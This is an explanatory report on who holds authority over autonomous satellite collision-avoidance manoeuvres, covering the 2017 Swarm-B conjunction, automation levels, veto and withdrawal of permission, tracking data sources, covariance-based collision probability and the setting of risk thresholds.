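# Who Decides in Autonomous Collision Avoidance: Authority, Vetoes and Withdrawal of Permission

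## The parts of a collision-avoidance decision and who can hold them

Autonomous collision avoidance is the use of software to predict that a vehicle may hit something and to choose or carry out a manoeuvre that prevents it. Airliners, fighter aircraft, ships, drones and satellites all have some form of it. On some vehicles a person must approve every manoeuvre, on others a person can only stop one, and on the fastest there is no time for a person to do either.

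Orbital traffic is growing quickly. *Collision avoidance*, a page by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports over 40,000 catalogued objects and more than 18,000 active satellites in April 2026. A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit, and the time of closest approach is when they are predicted to be nearest each other.

### One conjunction, from warning to burn

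On 24 January 2017 the European Space Agency's (ESA) Space Debris Office warned the controllers of Swarm-B, one of three satellites that measure the Earth's magnetic field. According to ESA's *Anatomy of a debris incident* (2017), a 15 cm piece of the former Cosmos 375 would pass the satellite at 23:11 GMT the next day, 39 hours after the warning. The forecast miss distance was 361 m, but ESA (2017) noted on its operations blog that the debris could easily come much closer.

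The spacecraft operations manager, Frank-Jürgen Diekmann, called a meeting of flight controllers, a flight dynamics specialist and the debris analysts. The mission manager, Rune Floberghagen, took part from ESA's centre near Rome, and the final decision was his. The specialists calculated that raising the orbit by about 35 m would bring the risk below the threshold the mission managers had set. Controllers then wrote commands to shut down the instruments, turn the satellite, fire the cold-gas thrusters for about 44 seconds and resume science. The sequence would start about 45 minutes before the encounter, while the satellite was out of contact with the ground.

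Fifteen hours before the flyby, the controllers sent up the commands fully enabled, so the burn would go ahead without further action from anyone. During the same radio pass, Swarm-B sent down 20 hours of fresh GPS data, and US military radar supplied newer tracking of the debris. ESA's analysts computed the risk with and without the burn and found that the risk without it was now well within the threshold. At 10:40 GMT Floberghagen asked everyone for a recommendation, and the team removed the commands.

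So the burn never took place. ESA says most initial alerts end this way. Swarm-B's sister satellite Alpha did have to manoeuvre on 30 June 2022, to avoid another piece of debris. ESA's *Swarm dodges collision during climb to escape Sun’s wrath* (2022) reports that the team had eight hours' notice, when more than 24 is usual. They planned and flew the manoeuvre in four hours, after cancelling a different burn scheduled for a few hours after the encounter.

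### Six powers and five kinds of holder

The Swarm-B case shows most of the powers that any such arrangement has to assign to somebody.

| Power | What its holder does | Holder for Swarm-B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Predicts where both objects will be, and how uncertain that is | US military tracking for the debris, ESA flight dynamics for the satellite |
| Compare | Weighs the possible responses, including none, and the risk each one leaves | Space Debris Office and flight dynamics |
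| Authorise | Permits a manoeuvre, singly or in advance | Mission manager |
| Execute | Carries the manoeuvre out | Commands stored on board |
| Stop | Prevents a manoeuvre or breaks it off | Mission manager, as long as a radio pass remained |
| Withdraw permission | Ends a system's freedom to start future manoeuvres | Nobody: ESA had approved one burn, not a class of them |

Official descriptions usually have fewer parts. NASA's handbook of best practices (2026) lists three: screening, which checks one trajectory against all others for conjunctions; risk assessment, which estimates how likely a collision is and what it would destroy; and mitigation, any action that lowers the risk. The list covers the work adequately but does not treat authority as a separate item. *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026) proposes three layers instead: an evidence layer that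 estimates where the objects are, a decision layer that compares options, and an authority layer that sets which manoeuvres a system may start, under what conditions, and who can veto them or end the permission.

His essay is an opinion piece, but its figures show why the third layer matters. At ESA, a collision probability (a number computed from predicted positions, their uncertainty and the sizes of the objects) above 1 in 10,000 typically sets several teams to work on preparing a manoeuvre. SpaceX has told the US communications regulator that its Starlink satellites manoeuvre above 3 in 10 million. Exceeding the threshold therefore starts a discussion at ESA but a manoeuvre at Starlink, and anyone judging a division of powers has to ask which of these a given threshold triggers.

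Five kinds of party can hold the powers, and the screening body holds the least. For objects in Earth orbit, this is mostly US Space Command, for which the 19th Space Defense Squadron compares trajectories with the catalogue. The squadron issues conjunction data messages, standard notices that give both objects' predicted positions and velocities at closest approach and the uncertainty in them. *CAMmary* (Pavanello, De Maria and colleagues, 2025), a review of manoeuvre design methods, calls these messages proximity alerts rather than collision warnings. According to NASA, the military squadrons are not tasked with assessing the risk, so operators must do it themselves or hire someone.

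The operator holds most of the remaining parts of the decision. NASA (2021) makes each satellite's owner or operator responsible for deciding on manoeuvres and executing them. NASA's analysis group, Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis, computes the risk for the agency's uncrewed missions and helps to plan a response, but the mission team decides. "The operator" can therefore mean several offices with different powers, as it did at ESA, where the analysts who recommended the burn could not order it.

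Onboard software is the third possible holder, but the literature disagrees about how much of the decision it holds today. McHugh, Gago and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Concepts and Design of Mitigation Actions for Collision Avoidance*, write that Starlink satellites make the go/no-go decision on board, using their own navigation data and conjunction messages relayed by the operator. Pavanello and colleagues (2025) think that only the design of the manoeuvre could realistically move on board, not the decision whether to fly it. Both accounts agree that screening stays on the ground. DLR confirms that SpaceX automates the decision with probability thresholds, but not where the computation runs. The automation is therefore well supported, while the claim that it happens on board rests on the 2023 paper.

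If the second object is a working satellite, its operator also has a part in the decision. NASA counts sending that operator an ephemeris, a table of predicted positions over time, as mitigation if the other satellite is to do the avoiding. One company may then do the estimating while another carries out the maneuver. ESA's *CREAM* describes a planned automated avoidance system in which software would help operators negotiate and might pass disagreements to a mediation service.

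The last party is the licensing authority. In the United States, the FCC (communications), the FAA (aviation) and the Department of Commerce regulate commercial space operations. NASA defers to them and reviews licence applications at the request of the FCC and the FAA. None of these arrangements gives a regulator a role in deciding how to respond to an individual conjunction. A regulator can set conditions before launch and read reports afterwards, such as the one in which SpaceX disclosed its threshold. The CREAM plans allow for monitoring by future regulators, which would let them follow events more closely but would not give them a role in the decision.

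### Stages and levels of automation

Research on people and machines has two standard tools for describing how the two divide a decision. The older is the ten-level scale of automation in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles. The scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. At level 2 the computer offers a set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one.

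The important boundaries for authority are in the middle of the scale. At level 5, the computer needs the person's consent to carry out its proposal. At level 6, it carries out the proposal unless the person vetoes it. From level 7 up, it acts without waiting for the person. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in whether it informs the person afterwards: always at level 7, on request at level 8, and when the program's own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10, the person has no part in the process.

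A single automation level describes a satellite operation poorly, because one operation can be at several levels at once. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed this by splitting the task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can then choose a level for each stage. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected.

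The level of automation varied widely between stages in the Swarm-B case. The analysis combined software tools with manual calculation, and the decision was made entirely by people in a meeting. The implementation was as automatic as possible, and the satellite was due to turn, fire and recover while out of contact with the ground. DLR describes a similar pattern across the industry. Models already do the screening, calculate the critical parameters and optimise the manoeuvre, while many organisations keep analysts on call around the clock for the go/no-go decision. SpaceX has automated that step as well. Two operators could therefore use much the same software in the other three stages and differ only in the go/no-go decision, which determines whether a person has any say before the burn.

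The four stages are still defined for one person and one machine. *The 4D LINT model of function allocation*, a taxonomy for vehicle operation, adds dimensions to the old scale: where control is located, how many agents share it, and how the allocation changes over time. The location of control matters for satellites. Pavanello and colleagues distinguish automation on the ground, which can send a command only when the satellite passes a station, from automation on board, which needs only the conjunction message and can adjust a manoeuvre late. Both may be equally automatic, but they give a person different chances to intervene.

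### Consent, veto, override and withdrawal

A manoeuvre that requires consent does not start until a person approves it, whereas one subject to a veto goes ahead unless a person stops it. Swarm-B moved from consent to a veto within a day, with no change in who was in charge, because the commands were uploaded already enabled. Before the upload, the satellite would have stayed in its orbit if nobody could reach Floberghagen, but afterwards the same failure would have led to a burn. The team exercised the veto by removing the commands before the manoeuvre began.

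Override is the power to take over or cancel a manoeuvre that has started. Short burns leave little time for it, and nobody on the ground could have interrupted the 44 seconds of thrust that took place out of contact. Longer burns leave more time. McHugh and colleagues cite the MICROSCOPE satellite, whose weak thrusters needed 12 hours to change the size of its orbit by 100 m. If a ground pass fell in the sixth hour of such a manoeuvre and new tracking showed that the danger was gone, a controller could override the manoeuvre by cutting the thrust. The satellite would then be in an orbit that was in neither the original prediction nor the manoeuvre plan.

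Withdrawal applies to a class of manoeuvres and presupposes a standing permission, the written conditions under which a system may start a manoeuvre without asking anyone. Suppose the operator of a large constellation discovers that its conjunction messages have been arriving a day late, and switches every satellite back to asking first. The operator has not rejected any particular manoeuvre, and a burn already under way may well finish, but the system may no longer start another without asking. The ten levels cover neither withdrawal nor override, because they describe how a person and a computer share one decision but not how the sharing begins or ends. A specification that gives only a level of automation therefore leaves two of the four human powers undefined.

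### How time limits the choice

The time between a usable warning and the last moment to act differs between vehicles by a factor of tens of thousands. The entries for ships and aircraft are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Vehicle | Time usually available | What a person can do about a single manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Days to hours | Consult others, consent, veto; override only in a long burn with contact |
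| Ship | Minutes | Consent, veto or override, if already watching the situation |
| Airliner | Tens of seconds | Follow or refuse an instruction from the cockpit |
| Fighter near the ground | About a second or two | Override at most |

An airliner's pilots have no time to consult anyone outside the cockpit, so the power to refuse must belong to someone already in it. When a fighter is about to hit the ground, there isn't time even for the pilot to approve the automatic recovery, so it has to begin without approval.

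Satellite operators can use only part of the comparatively long time between a warning and a flyby. Swarm-B had two radio passes over its station at Kiruna in Sweden between the first warning and the flyby. The upload took one, which left one for changing course. McHugh and colleagues estimate that a satellite in a common type of polar orbit, if served by a single station, may pass over it only about once every 12 hours. Links between satellites could let its operator decide almost 12 hours later. The researchers think that operators of geostationary satellites, which are always in view, could decide three to six hours before closest approach instead of 12 by using manoeuvres optimised for a late start.

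By contrast, electric thrusters are weak and must start firing long before the encounter. The operator therefore has to commit early, on poorer predictions, and will approve more manoeuvres that later data would have shown to be needless. A late veto is more useful than an early one because it can draw on newer tracking data. Tracking from less than a day before the encounter spared Swarm-B a burn. ESA has commissioned studies of ways to guarantee late access to spacecraft, with the stated aim of involving human operators later and reducing false alarms.

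Even when each conjunction leaves hours for a decision, there may be too many for people to decide each one. ESA reported in 2017 that a mission like Swarm produced several hundred potential events a year, of which about ten turned out to be critical and one or two led to a manoeuvre. A mission manager can hold a meeting about each of those. Oktenli cites 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres by Starlink satellites in six months, or more than 1,100 a day. People who nominally held a veto over each of these would almost never use it. They can still write the standing permission before any conjunction arises and withdraw it between manoeuvres, however little time a single encounter allows.

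## Assigning responsibility for positions and their uncertainty

For Swarm-B, ESA supplied the satellite's position and the US military supplied the debris's. Most operators depend on a similar combination because they can measure their own satellites' positions but have no sensors that can detect a piece of debris. Even a mission manager with full authority over a burn may therefore have to accept someone else's estimate of the other object's position and its uncertainty.

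### From observations to a covariance

A tracking organisation starts with observations, such as radar ranges, telescope sightings or a satellite's own GPS readings. Its software finds the orbit that fits them best and projects it forward in time, allowing for gravity, air drag and the pressure of sunlight. Because every observation contains some error, many slightly different orbits would fit almost as well. The covariance measures the spread of those orbits at a future moment, which shows how uncertain the predicted position is in each direction. This uncertainty grows the further ahead the software predicts. In low orbits it usually grows fastest along the direction of flight, because a small error in estimating drag makes the object arrive earlier or later than predicted.

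An object's predicted position is more uncertain when there are few observations of it. SpaceX's *Stargaze*, which describes the company's own tracking system, notes that conventional sensors observe an object only a limited number of times a day and that volatile space weather adds to the uncertainty.

A covariance normally covers measurement and modelling errors but not a change to the satellite's planned manoeuvres. If a satellite fires its thrusters after the last observation, it may end up kilometres outside the region the covariance describes.

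### Where the data come from

For most operators, the US military is the default supplier of position data. According to Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, the 18th Space Defense Squadron collects the catalogue of objects and the 19th screens operators' trajectories against it. *Automating Maneuvers* (Newman and Hejduk, 2024) describes the procedure. An operator submits an ephemeris that includes any planned burns. The 19th places a volume around each object, small for a large working satellite and large for small debris, and follows the objects along their predicted paths, typically for a week. If two volumes intersect, it sends the operator a conjunction data message. It also screens a second version of the satellite's path, which the military computes from its own tracking alone. The operator can therefore receive two sets of warnings that disagree about the same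 satellite.

The squadron runs this comparison every eight hours. An operator that submits a plan just after one run waits nearly eight hours for the next, and if that run misses the plan, it waits eight more. Newman, of NASA, and Hejduk, of the Aerospace Corporation, therefore tell operators of satellites that plan their own manoeuvres to allow 16 hours between sharing a plan and flying it. Swarm Alpha's controllers had half that time in 2022. Planning a burn in seconds therefore helps little under this timetable. Newman and Hejduk call true autonomy incompatible with satellite operations, because a satellite cannot work out by itself what its neighbours intend.

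The Department of Commerce is supposed to take over this service for civil and commercial operators. A 2018 directive gave it the task, and in October 2024 the military announced a phased transfer to the department's Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026). The new system is much faster. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Implements Program Increment 1.2* (2025) reports that since May 2025 test users have been able to submit an ephemeris at any time and get results within two to five minutes. It also announced a full release for early 2026.

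That release slipped, and on 26 August Jewett (2026) reported in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* that the system had taken on more than 70 satellite owners but was still a pilot. The administration had requested $11 million for the whole Office of Space Commerce in fiscal 2027, down from $52.5 million in 2026. FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty* describes a House hearing at which Representative Zoe Lofgren objected that the request contained no money to continue TraCSS. The office's director, Taylor Jordan, replied that the work would continue. He had not settled whether the government or a contractor would own the system, or whether users would pay fees. An operator writing procedures now can treat TraCSS as a fast second source, but would be unwise to drop the squadron's service.

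Fast screening does not make the tracking data newer. If a radar last observed a fragment ten hours ago, a screening result that arrives in two minutes is still based on that observation.

An operator's own ephemeris can include planned burns, which sensors cannot observe in advance. Payload, a space industry news outlet, reports that military trackers may lack information about manoeuvres or have trouble modelling them. In a 2022 trial for the Department of Commerce, which focused on geostationary satellites, the software company COMSPOC used data that operators share through a clearinghouse, the Space Data Association. COMSPOC assessed its results as seven times more accurate than the current standard. That figure needs independent confirmation because the company was assessing its own product, but knowing the planned burns very likely helps.

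NASA and SpaceX have tested a hub that gives an ephemeris more formal weight. They developed it with several partners for Starling, four small NASA satellites that fly close to Starlink's. An operator can submit a path as a candidate to see what conjunctions it would cause, ask the hub to record it as definitive if screening finds no serious conjunction, or declare it definitive whatever the screening shows. Once a path has passed screening and entered the database, the operator has a right to it but must follow it or submit another. The project required the hub to answer within one minute, so that a satellite could send down its plan and receive the result during a single ground contact.

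SpaceX runs Stargaze, the newest of the large tracking systems. It uses star trackers, the small cameras that satellites use to find their orientation from the stars. Nearly 30,000 of these cameras on Starlink satellites together record other objects crossing their field of view about 30 million times a day. SpaceX says it updates orbits in near real time and delivers screening results within minutes. Other operators get the warnings free if they submit their own ephemerides.

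However, the cameras miss much of the debris. UA.News' *US military granted SpaceX access to sensitive data*, citing the *Guardian*, puts Stargaze's minimum trackable size at about half a metre, compared with about 10 cm for military sensors. At that limit, Stargaze would have missed the 15 cm fragment that approached Swarm-B. A government expert in Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system* also says that the data help only operators in the lower part of low Earth orbit.

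| Source | Covers | Screening | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19th Space Defense Squadron | Military catalogue, objects from about 10 cm in low orbit | Every 8 hours | Often lacks manoeuvre plans |
| TraCSS | Operators' ephemerides against catalogued objects | 2 to 5 minutes on demand | Still a pilot, with uncertain funding |
| Operators' ephemerides | Their own satellites, including planned burns | None; another party must do it | Uneven quality, no debris |
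| NASA and SpaceX hub | Satellites whose operators take part | Under 1 minute required | Little or no debris |
| Stargaze | Objects from about half a metre in lower orbits | Minutes | Small debris, higher orbits |

### How the uncertainty changes the answer

For a small object, and an uncertainty that is equal in both directions, the collision probability is approximately

Pc = (R² / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

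Here R is the sum of the two objects' radii, d is the predicted miss distance, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in the objects' relative position. The two directions lie in the plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion. The formula multiplies the area of the target, πR², by the height of a two-dimensional bell curve at distance d from its centre. It works when R is much smaller than σ. In practice the error is usually larger in one direction than in the other, so operators' software needs a more complicated calculation, but σ has the same kind of effect there.

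Suppose that R is 10 m and that the objects are due to miss each other by 200 m.

| σ | R² / 2σ² | exp(−d² / 2σ²) | Pc | Above 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.02 | 0.00034 | 0.000007 | No |
| 100 m | 0.005 | 0.135 | 0.0007 | Yes |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.98 | 0.00005 | No |

The predicted miss distance is 200 m in every row. With a σ of 50 m, a collision would need an error of four standard deviations, which is very unlikely, but with a σ of 100 m it would need only two. With a σ of 1,000 m, the possible positions cover such a large area that very little of the probability falls on a target 10 m in radius.

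Newman and Hejduk report that most operators who use collision probability act when it exceeds 1 in 10,000. Such an operator would move its satellite only if σ were between about 65 m and 690 m. The probabilities in all three rows exceed SpaceX's much lower threshold. Whoever states the uncertainty therefore partly decides whether the satellite moves, even if a second person chose the threshold and a third signs the order.

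The bottom row is the most dangerous to misread. With a σ of 1,000 m, even a predicted direct hit, with d at zero, gives a probability of only 5 in 100,000, so an operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would never move on such data. Beyond a certain point, worse tracking lowers the probability, an effect analysts call dilution. If the covariance is realistic, the figure fairly summarizes what is known at that moment, but it is low because nobody knows where the objects will be, whereas with a σ of 50 m it is low because the tracking has all but ruled out a collision. New observations could still turn the 1,000 m case into the 100 m case, so the right response is to ask for more tracking.

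A simple way to catch such cases is to compare the threshold with the highest probability that any σ could give. For a given miss distance d, that maximum occurs when σ equals d/√2, which is 141 m in the example and gives a probability of about 9 in 10,000. If the maximum is below the threshold, no value of σ would justify a burn, and the quality of the covariance matters less. If the maximum is above the threshold but the calculated probability is below it, the result depends on σ, and someone should ask where σ came from.

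### What SpaceX finds wrong with other operators' data

SpaceX (2026) makes the most detailed recent complaint about the ephemerides that operators share in its half-yearly report to the US communications regulator. The company writes that many operators provide no ephemeris or covariance, that some let their uploads lapse for long periods, and that others share data only before a planned manoeuvre or after radar screening has found a high-risk conjunction. It adds that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither ephemerides nor contact details. By October 2026 SpaceX was calling unshared ephemerides the primary collision hazard in low Earth orbit, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026).

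The data that operators do share can also be wrong. SpaceX describes ephemerides that put satellites on suborbital or highly elongated paths when they were actually in stable circular orbits. Software can reject those automatically, but predictions that drift from the satellite's real path, or are consistently off in one direction, are harder to spot. Overly optimistic covariances are the hardest, because an ephemeris with understated uncertainty looks like an unusually precise one.

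In the formula, an understated covariance can sharply lower the collision probability. Independent errors add as squares, so if one satellite's position is uncertain by 95 m and the other's by 30 m, the combined σ is about 100 m and the probability in the example is 7 in 10,000. If the first operator states 40 m instead of 95, the combined σ falls to 50 m and the probability to 7 in a million. The second operator then gets no warning and sees no reason to move, because of a number it did not choose and may be unable to check.

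All this is SpaceX's own account. The company lists difficulties without giving counts, naming other companies or comparing its own ephemerides with anyone else's by the same test. It also has a commercial interest in stricter rules for competitors. But it has unusually good grounds for an opinion, because it operates thousands of satellites whose software has to act on other operators' data. A third party with independent tracking could also confirm or refute the kinds of faults it lists.

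### Who judges whether the data are good enough

When the operator's ephemeris and the catalogue disagree, someone has to decide which one prevails. For a satellite that manoeuvres, the operator's ephemeris is the better default because it includes planned burns. SpaceX wants operators to be the definitive source, even over its own tracking, and publishes Starlink's ephemerides every hour. Debris has no operator to supply an ephemeris. According to SpaceX, the military may take from one day to several weeks to catalogue newly launched satellites after deployment, and until then the operator's ephemeris may be the only one available.

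A default should no longer apply when the observations contradict it. Suppose the ephemeris and the radar solution each have a σ of 50 m but put the satellite 600 m apart. Two such estimates should typically differ by about 70 m, so at least one is wrong by far more than its covariance implies. Averaging them would produce a position that neither source supports. The operator should calculate the risk with each and treat the higher figure as real until it can explain the disagreement. The cause may simply be an unannounced burn. In late 2025 a satellite whose operator shared no ephemeris made such a burn five hours before it passed a Starlink satellite.

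Someone must also be able to declare data too poor to act on. Newman and Hejduk warn that a collision probability alone is often not enough to judge the risk, and that a manoeuvre planned on poor data can make an approach more dangerous. The formula shows why such a manoeuvre may also achieve little. At a σ of 100 m, increasing the predicted miss from 200 m to 400 m cuts the probability by a factor of about 400. At a σ of 1,000 m, the same change cuts it by only about 6%, so the operator would use fuel and disrupt the mission while keeping nearly all of the risk.

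A declaration that the data are unusable has the same practical effect as a veto, since the satellite stays where it is. An analyst who makes it alone has taken the mission manager's decision, possibly without either of them noticing. It is safer for the analyst to make the technical finding and for the person who can authorise a manoeuvre to decide what to do. The finding should go to that person with a request for new tracking and the latest time at which new data could still change the outcome. Software needs the same separation, because a program that handles "low probability" and "unusable data" in the same way will treat the conjunctions with the worst tracking as the safest.

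Checking whether covariances are realistic takes longer, because the checker needs a record of past predictions to compare with the positions that later tracking established. If the stated σ was right, and equal in both directions, about 86% of the errors should lie within 2σ and about 99% within 3σ. An operator with 30 errors out of 100 beyond 3σ has been understating its uncertainty, whatever the reason.

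SpaceX urges operators to run this test on themselves, but an operator that understates its uncertainty has little incentive to find out, since its neighbours bear part of the consequences. SpaceX also encourages the FCC or another agency to evaluate the quality of ephemerides. A regulator can attach consequences to a bad result, but only for the companies it licenses, and the operators that share least are mostly outside American jurisdiction. A screening body is better placed to evaluate quality because it already holds both the ephemerides and independent tracking of the same satellites. TraCSS would be well suited to this work. The Office of Space Commerce's *AC IPT Publications*, a list of its technical studies, includes a 2024 assessment of data quality requirements. If the screening body published results for each operator, others could widen unreliable covariances before using them,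 including those for foreign satellites.

### Relying on the largest operator's data

Stargaze could also do much of this checking, which raises the question of how far other operators should rely on SpaceX. The company's main argument is speed. It says its software planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour of detecting the late-2025 burn, and that conventional radar and slower screening could not have supported such a response. This is again the company's own account, but the general point is hard to dispute, because a system that screens every eight hours may produce nothing in the last five hours before a close approach. SpaceX also has a strong reason to keep the tracking good, because it has more satellites exposed to a collision than anyone else.

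Richard DalBello, former head of the Office of Space Commerce, argues in Breaking Defense that civil traffic coordination needs a neutral, standards-based foundation that does not depend on one operator's platform, incentives or terms of service. His concern becomes practical when one of the two satellites in a conjunction is a Starlink. SpaceX may then supply the other operator with the warning and both satellites' positions and covariances, while also deciding whether to move its own satellite. There is no sign that SpaceX has misused this role, but an operator in a dispute would need evidence from another source, and SpaceX could change the terms of its free service or end it.

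A data exchange with the military has made the matter more pressing. EconoTimes, summarising September 2026 reports by Breaking Defense, writes that SpaceX supplies Stargaze observations and receives data from the military's High Accuracy Catalog. An official said that SpaceX may use the data internally but not for commercial benefit. The agreement is not public. The Insider's *Пентагон предоставил SpaceX эксклюзивный доступ к секретным данным отслеживания космических объектов*, a Russian-language report on the same story, describes exclusive access to secret data, but a Space Force spokesperson said that the exchanges with companies contain no classified information and that several companies take part. It remains unclear whether SpaceX's level of access is exclusive.

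There are good technical reasons for the exchange. A SpaceX manager quoted by The Insider concedes that Starlink satellites detect small objects poorly and calls radar data an extremely valuable complement. Rival tracking companies fear a competitive disadvantage, though EconoTimes notes that they had no evidence of any change in Stargaze's products. The risk for operators is that Stargaze and the military catalogue could come to depend on each other. An error in one could then appear in both, so agreement between them would no longer count as independent confirmation.

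Other suppliers include LeoLabs, which has its own radars and claims to track 99.3% of the objects in the military's public catalogue. It has licensed its data to the government, which will study how to integrate a fully commercial catalogue into TraCSS. SatNews (2025) puts that catalogue at nearly 25,000 objects. In November 2026 the Pentagon signed a conditional commitment to lend $150 million for the company's radar infrastructure, according to Newsroom America. Small operators will be tempted to do without commercial radar because it costs money and Stargaze is free. They could reasonably use Stargaze to detect unannounced manoeuvres quickly, and keep a radar-based source for small debris and for any conjunction with a SpaceX satellite.

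## Comparing responses and accepting the remaining risk

An operator that trusts its conjunction data enough to act on them can still choose to do nothing, wait for better tracking, make a small burn early or make a larger one late. Every option leaves some risk, and somebody accepts that risk, whether or not anyone documents the decision.

### Four responses to one conjunction

In the earlier example, two objects have a combined radius of 10 m and a predicted miss distance of 200 m. One day before closest approach, σ is 100 m and the collision probability is about 7 in 10,000. Suppose the operator acts when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, and new tracking will halve σ to 50 m before the last chance to burn.

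| Response | Fuel and service | Risk left | New conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No cost | 7 in 10,000 | None, because the path stays the same |
| Wait for tracking | No fuel yet, but staff must stay available | Below 1 in 10,000 in about three cases out of four; otherwise a late burn | None from waiting, but less time to check a late burn |
| Burn 24 hours ahead | Speed change of about 0.7 mm/s and an interruption that may prove needless | About 3 in a million | The satellite drifts further from its old path until another burn corrects it |
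| Burn 3 hours ahead | Speed change of about 3.4 mm/s and an interruption at short notice | About 3 in a million | The burn may come before any screening result |

The figure for waiting follows from the covariance because the stated σ, if it is right, also determines how far new tracking is likely to shift the predicted miss distance. In about 75% of cases the revised probability will fall below the threshold. In the rest it will stay above the threshold and often rise. For example, a revised miss distance of 100 m gives a probability of 27 in 10,000. Averaged over these outcomes, the risk is still 7 in 10,000. Waiting only shows whether the conjunction is dangerous, so it is worthwhile only if the operator can still burn afterwards.

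NASA reports that most conjunctions drop to a low risk as tracking improves, and software that decides by itself has to allow for this. In *On-Board Collision Avoidance Applications Based on Machine Learning and Analytical Methods*, Gonzalo and Colombo point out that projecting today's uncertainty forward does not show how later observations will reduce it. They propose using machine learning for that part of the decision and ordinary orbital mechanics to design the burn.

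Early burns can be smaller because their effect accumulates. A burn along the direction of flight changes how long each orbit takes, so the satellite reaches the crossing point earlier or later, and the difference grows with every orbit. The shift in position is roughly 3 · Δv · t, where Δv is the change in speed and t is the time left. In the example, the early burn must raise the miss distance from 200 m to about 385 m. The late burn must raise it only from 100 m to about 210 m, because σ is smaller by then, but it has an eighth of the time.

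These figures hold only if the whole shift adds to the miss distance. When two objects meet almost head-on, changing the timing hardly helps, and the operator has to change the satellite's height instead, as ESA planned to do with Swarm-B.

On a 500 kg satellite with ordinary chemical thrusters, either burn would use less than a gram of propellant. For a single well-tracked conjunction, the interruption to service therefore probably matters more than the propellant used. This changes when tracking is poor, because with a σ of 1,000 m the operator would need a miss distance of about 2.4 km to reduce the risk to the same level.

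NASA says there is no clear rule for choosing between an early burn and a late one. In practice the choice often depends on whether staff will be available later and how much disruption a larger burn would cause. Some satellites without thrusters can turn to change their air drag, and thus their path, or to present their narrow side to the other object. Presenting the narrow side shrinks the target without increasing the miss distance, and NASA considers it much less effective.

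### How far a manoeuvre must lower the probability

A burn that brings the collision probability just below the threshold leaves almost as much risk as the operator was unwilling to accept. NASA therefore recommends reducing the probability to at least 1.5 orders of magnitude below the threshold, which means dividing the threshold by about 32. For a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the target is 3.2 in a million. The target is calculated from the threshold, not from the conjunction's initial probability, so the burn in the example has to reduce the risk by a factor of more than 200.

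NASA bases the figure on a study that found diminishing returns from larger reductions over a satellite's lifetime. This is plausible because the many conjunctions that never reach the threshold also contribute risk, and satellites don't perform burns to avoid them.

NASA's procedural requirements for missions (2023) allow a project manager to accept less than the 1.5-order reduction. The document uses "shall" for everything mandatory, but it lists the threshold and the reduction among the elements that a manager "considers".

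The standard for new conjunctions is looser. NASA asks operators to ensure that a burn does not push the risk of any other conjunction above 1 in 10,000. Suppose a burn cuts one risk from 1.1 in 10,000 to 0.03 in 10,000 but raises another from almost nothing to 0.9 in 10,000. The burn meets both standards, but the total risk falls by less than a fifth. NASA acknowledges that an operator could add up the risks of all conjunctions in the near future and plan on the total, but regards the simpler test as generally acceptable. An automated system should add up the risks, since it can do so easily.

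The operator can find new conjunctions by submitting the planned path for screening, or by asking in advance for messages about every object in a much larger volume and checking the path against those. The second method is quick and works for debris, but it misses any neighbouring satellite that is about to change course.

### Who sets the threshold

The common threshold of 1 in 10,000 cannot be calculated from a single conjunction. NASA says the right threshold depends on how much risk an operator tolerates and how many conjunctions it can handle. It defends 1 in 10,000 because that figure has historically balanced safety against disruption to missions, and suggests 1 in 100,000 for operators who want more caution. An operator with more conjunctions than it can handle may use a threshold ten times more lenient for those that would produce little debris, perhaps fewer than 50 pieces. *Determining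 Appropriate Risk Remediation Thresholds from Empirical Conjunction Data* (Hall, 2019) examined how thresholds vary with a satellite's remaining time in orbit, its size and how late its operator can commit to a burn.

These are all reasons for choosing a level of risk, and the operator usually chooses it. SpaceX now moves a satellite when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold about 330 times lower than the common one. The review by Pavanello and colleagues gives an earlier Starlink threshold of 1 in 100,000 and about 12 manoeuvres per satellite a year. From December 2025 to May 2026, the annual rate per satellite was about 36 for the first generation and 46 for the second. The lower threshold must account for part of the increase, but orbits also became more crowded, and SpaceX applies additional criteria based on miss distance.

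The word "conservative" can mean reluctant to accept risk or reluctant to manoeuvre. SpaceX uses it in the first sense, for a threshold that makes satellites move often. A study of analysts, discussed below, uses it in the second, for someone who almost never moves a satellite. A written policy should specify which meaning applies.

The choice is also a matter of public policy, because debris from a collision endangers operators who had no say in the threshold. ISO's *Space systems* (2026), an international standard, addresses criteria for avoidance manoeuvres and the priority of safety over mission objectives. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, Pultarova (2026) reports a proposal from Tommaso Sgobba, director of the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety. He wants regulators to make applicants for a constellation licence state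 how many avoidance manoeuvres they expect each year and whether their satellites have the fuel and automation to carry them out. An honest answer would have to include the threshold, so a regulator could examine it and object before granting the licence.

### The same risk repeated across a fleet

If each of n independent events leaves a collision probability of p, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A mission like Swarm has about ten critical conjunctions a year, or 100 in a decade. If each leaves a risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a collision over the decade is about 1%, which a mission manager might reasonably accept. A large fleet reaches 1,000 events much sooner than a mission like Swarm, and at the same risk per event, its chance of at least one collision by then is about 9.5%.

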